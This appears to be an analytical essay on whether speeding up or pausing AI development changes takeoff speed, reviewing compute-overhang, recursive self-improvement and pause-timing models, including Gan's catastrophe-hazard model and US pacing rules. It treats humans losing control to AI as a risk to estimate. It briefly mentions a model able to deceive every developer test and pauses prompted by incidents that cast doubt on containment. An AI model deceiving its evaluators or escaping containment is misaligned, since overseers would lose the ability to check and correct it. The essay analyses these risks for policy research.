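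Gloor applies this to transformative AI, AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. If it arrives after the ramp-up, developers can't respond by suddenly spending far more, because they already spend all they can. If it arrives during the ramp-up, they can still multiply their spending, whether or not they hurried earlier. In that case, speeding up mainly makes the AI arrive sooner.

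Suppose spending on the largest training run normally triples each year and can still grow 100-fold. Suppose also that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years and methods stay the same. The table compares normal growth in spending with accelerated growth of 10-fold a year.

| Training compute the AI needs | Growth in spending | AI arrives after | Further growth in spending possible |
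|---|---|---|---|
| 10× today's | 3-fold a year | 1.7 years | 16× |
| 10× today's | 10-fold a year | 0.9 years | 13× |
| 10,000× today's | 3-fold a year | 16.6 years | None |
| 10,000× today's | 10-fold a year | 16.6 years | None |

If the AI needs 10 times today's compute, acceleration brings it about nine months closer and barely reduces the spending still available for a rapid takeoff. If it needs 10,000 times today's compute, more spending can increase compute only 100-fold, so developers must also wait for chips to become 100 times cheaper, which takes 16.6 years with or without acceleration.

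In the second case, acceleration doesn't shorten the time available, and researchers get to study the largest affordable models about two years earlier. But takeoff is no slower, because spending would have reached its limit anyway. Gloor's condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. For acceleration to completely remove a spending overhang that normal growth would have left, the AI has to arrive after accelerated spending reaches the limit but before normal spending would have. In this example, that happens only if the AI needs between about 170 and 320 times today's compute.

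A pause works the same way. If the AI needs 10,000 times today's compute and developers pause for the first two years, spending reaches its limit in year 6 instead of year 4. That is still a decade before the AI arrives, so the pause doesn't affect takeoff. But if a cap held spending at today's level for the whole 16.6 years, developers could build the AI as soon as the cap ended by increasing spending 100-fold. Gloor likewise thought that slowing down too early might do little harm, but that slowing down too late would be impossible to correct.

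Better methods make the AI more likely to arrive while spending is still rising. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, an AI that would need 10,000 times today's compute with today's methods arrives after 3.7 years, slightly before spending peaks. With acceleration, it arrives after 3.3 years, when spending has already peaked. People would lose four to five months of preparation, and in return developers could no longer raise spending by a further factor of 1.7 during takeoff. Speeding up for this reason requires knowing quite precisely how much compute the AI will need.

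Gloor doubted that anyone knew this in 2023. Some researchers then thought that a slightly modified GPT-4, trained with a few orders of magnitude more compute, might be enough for transformative AI. An opponent of limits on compute could accept that risk and argue that the benefits of having no limits if transformative AI comes late outweigh the harm if it comes early. That argument requires late arrival to be fairly likely or the benefits to be very large.

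Total spending on AI is now too high to grow another 100-fold, since 100 times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026 would be well over half of the world's annual output. The compute used in a single training run can grow more, because each run uses only a small part of a developer's chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. In principle, OpenAI could have given those runs up to 10 times as much compute without buying more chips, but it would have had to stop its experiments.

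### A model in which speeding up backfires

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* includes hardware, software and spending. Its author had wondered whether investing early would make takeoff more gradual, but found that it could make takeoff more abrupt.

In the model, AI progress comes from higher investment, cheaper computation and better software, each with limited room for improvement. Developers gradually use up that room, and takeoff starts when the combined gains are equivalent to a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP. Because that threshold is fixed, larger gains from one source before takeoff leave more room for gains from the others afterwards.

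Software has the largest effect on the speed of takeoff because its stock is large and AI can use it up quickly. Finding a better method doesn't require a new factory, whereas a new supercomputer takes roughly a year to build. How fast AI uses the software stock depends on how many AI researchers a developer can run, which in turn depends on the gap between training and running costs:

1. A developer spends 100 times as much on a training run, which it uses to train a model 10 times as large on 10 times as much data.
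2. Each copy of the larger model takes 10 times as much compute to run, so 100 times as many chips can run 10 times as many copies.
3. The copies partly duplicate each other's work, so 10 times as many do only about √10, or 3.2, times as much research.

The rate at which AI finds new methods during takeoff therefore rises with the fourth root of investment.

To test the effect of early investment, the author modelled developers using up the investment stock three times as fast before takeoff. Without the training and running gap, maximum takeoff speed rose slightly, from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. With the gap, it more than doubled, from 24 to 52. The author treats these numbers as illustrative and puts more weight on the relative change.

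The effect of investing early depends on timelines. If they are long enough that investment will peak before takeoff anyway, investing early leaves all three stocks the same at the start of takeoff, as in the 10,000-fold example, and only gives researchers longer to study strong models. If AI comes before investment peaks, early investment replaces some software progress. Takeoff then starts with more undiscovered methods and more AI researchers to find them, so it is faster as well as sooner. On short timelines, the model is therefore less favorable to acceleration than Gloor's argument.

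One of the model's weaker assumptions is that the investment stock is fixed. A commenter on the post objected that the stock doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips, so a developer that waits will have more chips available. Growth since then supports the objection. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. But early spending may also increase the stock, as the LessWrong user yams argued.

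The model also assumes a tenfold software gain is equally valuable in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest otherwise, because the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. If many methods help only in large runs, early investment lets developers use software gains that would otherwise have stayed in the stock, leaving less for takeoff.

The author also thought the model might greatly overestimate how many AI researchers a developer could run. Models that reason for a long time before answering, or work in teams, need more compute per task, so a developer can run fewer of them at once. This could make takeoff safer. If developers used elaborate scaffolding to get 10 very expensive AI researchers in 2029, the number wouldn't jump from zero to 10,000 in 2030.

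Another commenter pointed out that technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only if nobody controls that speed. If governments or companies used a pause to develop ways to keep AI progress well below its maximum speed, a larger stock of unused improvements would matter less.

The post's warning against pausing applies mainly to pauses in software research. By the same reasoning, a cap on training spending that left researchers free to improve software would slow takeoff, because developers would reach takeoff with better methods and fewer copies of the AI. This assumes that investment would still be slow to deploy after the cap ended. If chips had piled up in finished data centres, developers could use them within weeks, which would remove the main thing slowing investment in the post's model.

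### Davidson's takeoff model

The backfire model borrows its general approach from Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. This starting point is earlier than the one most writers use.

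Davidson first estimates how much more difficult the second kind of AI is to train, then how quickly developers can close the gap. Difficulty is measured in effective compute:

effective compute = quality of software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

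Without any help from AI, effective compute in the largest training run would at first grow about 5-fold a year. Once developers could no longer give that run a larger share of the world's AI chips, growth would fall to about 2.5-fold a year. Closing a 10,000-fold gap would take about 8 years. The full simulation adds delays and bottlenecks, which raise this to about 12 years, and AI's own contribution to research and the economy, which then lowers it to about 5. When Davidson varied the uncertain inputs, the median takeoff lasted about 3 years, with 80% of results between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

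Closing a 10,000-fold gap takes 5.7 years at 5-fold growth a year and 10 years at 2.5-fold. If AI didn't help with research, speeding up could therefore lengthen takeoff by at most about 4.3 years, by using up the room for larger training runs beforehand. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson reports that automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, which would reduce the gain to less than 2 years. Even that gain requires the limit on chips to take effect just before takeoff rather than just after.

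Davidson also found that the easier powerful AI is to build, the faster takeoff will probably be. If it is easy, the gap between useful AI and fully capable AI can't be very large, and developers will probably still be using a small share of the world's chips when they start to cross it. Davidson's median estimate was that training fully capable AI with 2020 methods would take 10³⁶ FLOP. Lowering this to 10³¹ raised the chance of a takeoff in under a year from about 25% to 40%, and in under three years from 50% to 70%.

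This makes Altman's preferred combination of a short timeline and slow takeoff less likely if the timeline is short because AI is easy to build. Another of Davidson's results seems to favour that combination. If the difficulty of building fully capable AI is held fixed, a takeoff two years longer goes with that AI arriving about three years earlier, because AI good enough to help with research appears sooner and speeds up everything after it. But this result depends on how much harder it is to automate all tasks than to automate a fifth of them, which developers can't change by hurrying.

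The model leaves out some possible causes of slow progress, such as a shortage of data, and assumes that capability improves smoothly. Davidson warned that new evidence could easily change the probabilities. Three years later, Sarma and colleagues found that influential takeoff models still lacked independent validation. The link between AI being easier to develop and takeoff being faster is more reliable than any specific estimate in years, because it follows from simple limits on the size of the gap.

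### Can AI improve its own software without more chips?

Davidson expected less than a year between AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks and superintelligence, unless people chose to go slower. By then AI could increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold, so limiting spending would no longer be enough to keep takeoff slow. The speed of takeoff would depend on whether better software speeds up AI's research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

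Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even though the number of human researchers and chips stays constant. Their condition has three factors:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to software > 1

The return to research is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort. It is estimated at about 1, because both seemed to be tripling each year. The response of capability to software is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on many tests. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a factor of 6.5 in the formula. The condition is met if each extra point makes AI research at least 1/6.5, or 15%, more productive.

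Nobody has measured that effect directly, so they made a rough estimate. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no proven advantage. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. If the whole fourfold increase came from those 16 points, each point added about 9%, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high because it is self-reported. But 9% is an average, and each extra point probably helps more now than it did in early 2025.

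The conclusion also depends on how fast algorithms have improved. With Epoch AI's estimate of 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The same 9% would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which reverses the conclusion.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a similarly uncertain result with a different model. It distinguishes capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of that work AI can do per chip. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks. A software-driven intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

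The test for efficiency is whether each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the work AI can do per chip. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 doublings, barely above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The corresponding estimate for capability is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons and on how human working time is distributed across METR's 96 test tasks. Real research may contain more long or poorly defined tasks than METR's tests do, in which case AI would take over research more slowly.

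When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of cases. That figure depends on the chosen ranges, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of cases, and uncertainty about how fast it improves mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

The efficiency estimate measures research effort by growth in the laboratories' staff, about 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also count compute for experiments and assume that research inputs triple each year. Their figure lowers Tadepalli's return from 1.07 to 0.84, which would prevent an explosion.

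Even if AI starts to accelerate its own progress, the acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI may be much better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose a training run has two necessary steps that each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 10. The whole run then needs 55% of the original compute, a gain of only 1.8 times. Improving that step further can't raise the total gain above 2 times unless AI also improves the other step.

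### Are experiments the bottleneck?

Tadepalli's model counts only the compute used to run AI researchers, and leaves out the compute they need to test their ideas.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute. In their main model, the two are strong substitutes. If so, a developer with more AI researchers could choose its experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones, and progress could accelerate even with a fixed supply of chips.

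They got the opposite answer when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. Labour and compute then became strong complements, meaning that neither could replace the other to any real extent. Ten times as many researchers with the same number of chips would achieve little more than before. The data on research compute and wages were limited, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive.

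Developers value experiments enough to spend most of their research compute on them, but they made that choice when skilled researchers were scarce and expensive. If AI made research labour very cheap, developers might find methods that use fewer chips per discovery but weren't worth the effort before. Whitfill and Wu hope to settle the question with randomized trials, which could vary the amount of compute each researcher receives.

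### What would a larger chip stock do?

Suppose a pause or a construction boom leaves developers with 10 times as many chips as they would otherwise have had. Tadepalli's equations show how much this would speed up research if AI labour can replace human labour and experiments aren't a bottleneck. The table assumes the original chips supply AI labour equal to 10 times the human staff, and uses Tadepalli's baseline for how easily one research task can substitute for another. Research output is set to 1 when people do all the work.

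| Share of research tasks AI can do | Research output with the original chips | Research output with 10 times as many chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 |

When people still do half of the tasks, the extra chips raise output by only 27%, because the human half becomes the bottleneck. When AI can do 90%, the same chips raise output more than sixfold. A stock of chips therefore speeds up research much more if developers gain access to it after AI has taken over most research tasks. A pause that ends well before then is less dangerous in this respect, even if it leaves the same number of unused chips.

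In Tadepalli's model, extra chips let research start from a higher level but don't change whether progress can keep accelerating, which depends on how research affects capability and efficiency. If software can sustain an explosion, having fewer chips only delays it, and developers who hurried to use up the overhang would still face a fast takeoff. If software can't sustain one, extra chips produce a burst of progress that fades.

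Chips matter more if experiments are the bottleneck, because AI researchers would have more ideas than they could test, and each additional chip would let them test more. Reaching powerful AI while chips are scarce could then make takeoff slower, which supports Altman's preference for short timelines. But developers would have to get there through better methods. Buying chips early wouldn't help, because the chips used to train a model can run experiments as soon as training ends.

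A larger chip stock has its greatest effect if new methods work only in large training runs. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the level of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms have no effect once *A* exceeds *T*. Suppose both are 1 when a cap takes effect, and that algorithms and available compute each grow 4-fold before it ends. If capability were simply *A* × *T*, it would reach 4 under the cap and jump to 16 afterwards, a 4-fold increase. In the extreme version it stays at 1 under the cap and then jumps 16-fold.

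Past methods favoured large runs, but this may be partly because developers expected their runs to keep growing and looked for methods to suit larger ones. Under a long cap, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size. They would use those methods during the cap, so fewer gains would be left for the jump when it ends.

The table lists how each assumption affects the case for speeding up.

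| Assumption | Effect on the case for speeding up | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives before spending peaks | Weakens it, since AI comes sooner and takeoff is barely slower | Unknown, because nobody knows how much compute the AI needs |
| It arrives after spending peaks | Removes one objection, but slows takeoff only if spending would otherwise have peaked too late | Unknown for the same reason, and fast algorithmic progress makes it less likely |
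| The supply of chips keeps growing whether or not developers hurry | Strengthens it, since waiting leaves more chips for takeoff | Moderate for a year or two, weaker for longer periods |
| Early investment leaves more software gains for takeoff | Weakens the case for buying chips, but strengthens the case for software research | Weak, as it rests on the backfire model's arbitrary numbers |
| Powerful AI is easy to build | Weakens it, since takeoff is probably fast anyway | Good for the link to takeoff speed, but whether AI is easy to build is uncertain |
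| AI can accelerate its own software on fixed chips | Weakens it, since using up chips beforehand doesn't prevent a fast takeoff | Uncertain, with central estimates close to the threshold |
| Experiments limit AI research | Strengthens the case for better methods while chips are scarce, but weakens the case for buying chips | Mixed, since Whitfill and Wu found both answers |
| New methods pay off only in large runs | Strengthens the case for steady growth over a long cap | Moderate for past methods, unknown for future ones |

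## Does a faster catch-up cancel the safety gained by waiting?

When developers catch up quickly after a pause, people have less time to study each new generation of AI, but each generation also has less time to do harm before the next arrives. Proponents of the overhang argument usually ignore this benefit. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, weighs the two effects in a mathematical model. In one version, an early pause makes the whole transition slightly safer even though researchers learn nothing about safety during it.

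The paper is an unreviewed preprint by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Its inputs are judgments rather than measurements. Several come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example assumes that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control to AI. Gan chose most of the other numbers for illustration.

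### How the model works

Takeoff starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 between those points. The model has four parts.

Compute doubles every six months, whatever the developer does with it. At full speed, the developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers.

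Capability research moves the frontier at a speed *v*, in units of capability per month:

*v* = φ(*F*) × √(compute used for capability research)

Four times as much compute doubles the speed. The factor φ(*F*) grows tenfold during takeoff, because more capable AI is better at AI research. Together these effects make progress 28 times as fast at the end as at the start, and AI crosses the upper half of the capability range in only the last three months.

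Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, that keeps protecting people as AI becomes more capable. One month of safety research at the usual share of compute removes 8.3 percent of the hazard at every later level of capability.

Hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't happened yet:

hazard per month = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

Here the state hazard, *h*, is the danger that comes from an AI of the current capability existing. The longer people use a model, the more chances it has to act against them. The step hazard, *k*, is the danger from building a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It is measured per unit of capability gained, so it adds *k* × *v* per month. Both *h* and *k* rise steeply with capability.

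Hazards add up over time. If the total over a period is *H*, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 0.01 per month for a year totals 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a total of 1.386.

A developer that goes twice as fast spends half as long at each level, so people face half the state hazard there. The step hazard stays the same because the developer climbs the same distance. If we ignore safety knowledge, a slower climb is therefore more dangerous in this model. But a slower developer also reaches each level later, when it knows more about safety, and that reduces the danger.

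Growing compute makes it hard to slow takeoff by much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, calculates that halving a developer's research share extends takeoff from 18 months to only 22.1, because the developer reaches the later levels with more chips.

### A pause that teaches nothing

Suppose safety research has no effect at all, and a developer stops capability research for *d* months at capability *F*ₚ. It then resumes with its usual share of a larger stock of compute. The pause changes total hazard by

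Δ*H* = *d* × *h*(*F*ₚ) − ∫ *h*(*F*) × [time saved at level *F*] d*F*

where the integral runs from *F*ₚ to 1. The first term is the exposure while waiting. The second is the exposure that the developer avoids by crossing every later level faster. Step hazard cancels out, because the developer crosses the same levels with or without the pause.

For a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, the calculation goes as follows.

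1. The state hazard of the first AI is only 0.00235 per month, so waiting for 12 months adds 0.0282.
2. Compute grows 4-fold in those 12 months, so the developer restarts at twice the speed it would have had at the same capability. The advantage shrinks to about 1.35 times by the end of takeoff.
3. The climb takes 11.2 months instead of 18, which saves 0.201 of state hazard.
4. Total hazard falls by 0.173, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent.

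After pausing for 12 months, the developer finishes takeoff only 5.2 months late. In the model, this substantial catch-up growth is why the pause lowers risk, because the developer waits while its AI is weak and then moves faster once its AI is dangerous.

The reduction in risk from a pause depends little on when the pause starts, but waiting becomes more dangerous as the AI improves. Pauses that start after month 12.8 therefore raise the overall risk.

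| Month in which a 12-month pause starts | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | −4.7 points |
| 1.5 | −4.9 points |
| 10 | −3.6 points |
| 12.8 | 0 |
| 15 | +7.7 points |

For these figures, Gan rescales the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe without safety progress. With the original hazards, a takeoff without safety progress would almost certainly end in catastrophe, and a pause at the start would lower the probability by less than half a percentage point. If the takeoff lasted 36 months at full speed, the pause would lower the probability by 2.3 points.

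The result depends on state hazard rising with capability. If all levels were equally dangerous, the developer would gain nothing by spending its time at a low one, and a pause would add risk by making takeoff end later.

This result also depends on chips continuing to arrive. If compute did not grow during the pause, the developer would restart at its old speed and the probability would rise by about 0.7 points. If compute grew for only the first six months, perhaps because companies had stopped ordering chips, the probability would fall by about 1.9 points under Gan's equation. A larger stock of unused chips therefore makes an early pause safer here, the opposite of what the overhang argument predicts.

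### What if speed itself is dangerous?

The opposite conclusion follows if step hazard per month rises more than proportionally with speed. Doubling the speed would then halve the length of each step but more than double its monthly hazard, so each step would carry more risk overall. Gan credits this caveat to Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2026 working paper *Existential Risk and Growth* separates risk that builds up with time from risk that comes with progress.

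To see how much this matters, let the hazard per month be

*h* + *k* × *v*^*p*

where *p* measures how sharply danger rises with speed. Crossing one unit of capability takes 1/*v* months, so the total hazard is *h*/*v* + *k* × *v*^(*p*−1). The table is an illustration with *h* = *k* = 0.1, in which catch-up growth doubles the speed from 1 to 2.

| | Speed 1 | Speed 2, *p* = 1 | Speed 2, *p* = 2 |
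|---|---|---|---|
| Months needed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| State hazard | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Step hazard | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

If *p* is 1, as Gan assumes, doubling the speed cuts total hazard from 0.20 to 0.15. If *p* is 2, it raises the total to 0.25. The total stays the same when *p* is about 1.6. This threshold is lower when there is less state hazard. If *h* is 0.02 instead of 0.1, doubling the speed raises the total whenever *p* is above about 1.14.

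If we make the same change in the full model and leave the full-speed hazards unchanged, the 12-month pause at the start raises the probability of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points when *p* is 2, instead of lowering it by 4.72. The break-even value of *p* is again about 1.6.

Nobody has measured *p*, but there are reasons to think it is above 1. During a fast catch-up, testers have less time to find a model's faults before developers build on it, and a company in a hurry may postpone repairs. Belrose's worry about discontinuous progress is another reason, because rapid progress leaves developers fewer well-tested models to help align new ones.

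Skipping levels could also be worse than passing through them quickly. In the model, the developer still passes through every level after a pause, only faster, but a real developer might skip some. Under proportional step hazard, one large step is no more dangerous than several small ones of the same total height, which proponents of the overhang argument deny.

Some dangers, however, depend mainly on what a new model can do and hardly at all on how quickly developers built it. If a model is willing and able to deceive every test developers have, running the same tests for a few more months may not help. These dangers keep *p* closer to 1.

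### What waiting buys when safety research works

Once safety research has some effect, a pause also gives researchers more time before each later level. Catch-up growth reduces that extra time. After a 12-month pause at the start, the developer reaches the next level 12 months late but the last one only 5.2 months late.

If researchers keep working at the usual rate of 8.3 percent a month, the extra time makes the hazard at the restart 64 percent lower than it would otherwise have been at that capability. By the end of takeoff, the hazard is only 36 percent lower. A developer that fully returned to its old path would reach the last level on the original date, so the pause would lower the hazard at that level only if researchers had learned faster during it.

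They would learn faster if the developer moved its idle research compute into safety. In the model, this increases safety compute 11-fold but multiplies the rate of learning by only 2.16, because half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns to compute. A 12-month pause of this kind, started at the best time (month 1.5), cuts the modeled probability of catastrophe from 75 to 20 percent.

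The developer could lower the risk further by not catching up. A year into the pause it has four times as much compute, so it can reproduce its original pace with one eighth of its chips instead of half. Gan calls this a replay. Every level then arrives exactly 12 months late, and if the developer pauses at the start of takeoff, the probability of catastrophe falls to 15 percent. The rush after the pause therefore adds about 5 percentage points to the probability, much less than the 55 points that the pause removes even with the rush.

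The developer can use the chips that the replay doesn't need for serving customers or for more safety research. In the most cautious version, it spends the first year entirely on safety and then gives all its spare compute to safety. That leaves a 2 percent risk, but customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. A less cautious version starts with 7.5 months of safety research, then gives 21 percent of compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. It leaves an 8 percent risk, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

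These large reductions rest on a guess, so they aren't independent evidence that a pause works. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict risk limits could cut the probability of takeover from 75 to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan treated that guess as the effect of a 12-month pause and chose the productivity of safety research to match it, which is where the 8.3 percent comes from. The comparison between catching up and replaying is more informative, because both calculations use the same guess.

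The model also assumes that everything researchers learn about weak AI applies to strong AI. If half of that knowledge loses its value during takeoff, a 12-month pause at the start followed by a replay lowers the probability by 44 percentage points instead of 60.

### Pacing rules for one country

The AI Futures Project proposed four ways in which the US government could pace its own developers:

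1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers.
2. Compute floors, such as at least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results companies must publish. Publication removes most of the reason to disguise capability research as safety work, since rivals would get the results too.
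3. A lag on the models that companies use for AI research. For example, a company could use a model for this purpose only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A risk ceiling, such as a 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk.

The group recommends starting with the simplest rules and working towards the risk ceiling, with either compute floors or the model lag as an intermediate step. It expects a ceiling to work best if competent assessors run it, because companies could then meet it with safer designs or better monitoring as well as by slowing down. But it warns that companies would press the assessors to understate the danger, and that a government could use their subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked.

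The group thinks one country can slow down for at most about a year. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but expects China to need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. Gan therefore sets each rule so that it delays no level of capability by more than 12 months. The table shows how each rule changes the 75 percent probability of catastrophe, in percentage points. It also includes a rule that causes no delay because it takes compute for safety research only from customers.

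| Rule | Safety research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive | No effect at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Pause, with idle compute going to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Model lag | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| Risk ceiling | −10.5 | +24.5 | Not calculated |
| More safety compute, taken from customers | −29.1 | −7.4 | 0 |

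Compute floors work well when safety research is productive because they raise the share of compute that goes to safety research from 5 to 25 percent for the whole takeoff. When safety research achieves nothing, the floors only expose people to each level for longer. Pauses still help a little then, because the developer crosses the dangerous levels faster afterwards.

The model lag slows progress most near the end, when each extra month is most dangerous. It does much better if safety research improves with the amount of compute, lowering the probability by 36 points. It also does much better if the danger continues after takeoff, lowering the probability by 30 points, because what researchers learn in the last months then protects people for much longer.

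The risk ceiling does poorly because Gan assumes the developer carries on as usual until it reaches the limit in month 13, then slows down just enough to stay there. People therefore live with the maximum permitted hazard for many months. Under the policy with a 2 percent risk, the developer meets the same ceiling by doing safety research first. A ceiling limits the danger in each month, but the total risk also depends on how long takeoff lasts and how far below the limit the developer stays.

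A government also can't promise both a strict ceiling on hazard and a short delay without knowing how productive safety research is. Without any safety knowledge, the last AI in the takeoff would have a state hazard of 2.82 per month, about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492 for all companies together. Researchers would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If every chip went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months. An 18-month takeoff plus a year of delay gives them 30 months. But if research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no division of compute can meet the ceiling with only a year of delay.

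Compute floors can create an overhang of their own. Gan keeps them in place until takeoff ends. If a government lifted them earlier, a developer could immediately raise capability research from 7.7 percent of its compute to the original 50 percent, making progress about 2.5 times as fast. Until then, customers would have been using most of those chips. Ending the model lag could cause a similar surge, because companies would already have newer models ready to do research.

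The AI Futures Project worries more about an overhang after an international agreement than after domestic pacing. Such an agreement could last for years and keep much more compute out of AI development. The project calls this compute "dry tinder" that could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. Gan models agreements between countries separately.

### Should a pause come early or late?

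In Gan's main scenario the best time to pause is the beginning of takeoff. Imagine first that compute stands still during the pause, so there is no catch-up growth. One more month of waiting then lowers total hazard by about

*m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the hazard still ahead and *w* is the hazard of standing still for that month. At the start, with the usual amount of safety research, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It declines as takeoff proceeds, because less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce and the present AI becomes more dangerous to keep. After month 15.9 it is negative.

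The AI Futures Project prefers to save most of the slowdown for late in takeoff, when more capable AI could help with safety research and governance. The model supports this old argument that late time is worth more than early time only under fairly demanding conditions. If safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff but all early knowledge remains useful, the best time to pause is still the start. If half of the early knowledge also loses its value, the best starting date moves to month 9.2, which is still well before the final rush. The pause followed by a replay then lowers the probability by 47.9 points instead of 44.8.

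In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) favours pausing after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it fully. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who will die of other causes unless someone develops AI that can cure them. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, and a failed launch kills everyone. Launching at once increases average life expectancy as long as the chance of failure is below 97 percent. Waiting can still be better if safety research lowers that chance. The best delay in years is

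(1/*r*) × ln[*q*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *q* is the risk of launching now, *r* is the continuous yearly rate at which safety research reduces it, *m*₀ is the present death rate of 1/40 a year and *m*₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400. If the logarithm is negative, the best delay is zero. The table applies the formula to a present risk of 50 percent.

| Fall in the risk for each year of safety research | Best delay |
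|---|---|
| 1 percent | None |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years |
| 90 percent | 1.7 years |

Very slow safety progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress finishes most of the work quickly, so the longest delays fall in between.

A more detailed version divides time into phases before and after AGI exists. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress once researchers can study the real system and get help from it, then about a year of fast progress, and slower progress after that. He summarises the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years after AGI is ready. In some cases people also do better by reaching AGI sooner, because the productive period of safety research then starts earlier.

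People disagree about timing partly because they take different moral standpoints. Someone who counts future generations as well as people alive today would accept longer delays, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a delay would harm them relatively little. Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work.

The two models also differ about the danger of an AI that exists but isn't yet in general use. In Bostrom's main calculations, people who wait face only the ordinary risk of death. When he doubles that risk once AGI exists, the best pause becomes only modestly shorter. In Gan's scenario, the last AI in the takeoff has a state hazard of about 0.6 per month even after the usual safety research, so keeping it for one month would mean a 45 percent chance of catastrophe.

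A late pause is therefore attractive only if developers can contain the AI while they study it. The incidents behind OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that they can't assume containment will work. A developer could reduce the danger by shutting the model down, but its researchers would then lose most of the benefit of having it.

Bostrom lists an overhang among many ways a badly run pause could backfire, and warns of "explosive advances" when the pause ends. In a more extreme case, the pause would last until ordinary consumer hardware could run dangerous AI, and no government could then control it. He doesn't include these effects in his calculations, so the resulting recommended delays don't account for what happens when development restarts.

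A brief late pause leaves less compute unused than a long one, because the stock of compute grows only about 40 percent in three months. But according to Tadepalli's equations, extra chips speed up research far more once AI can do most of the research.

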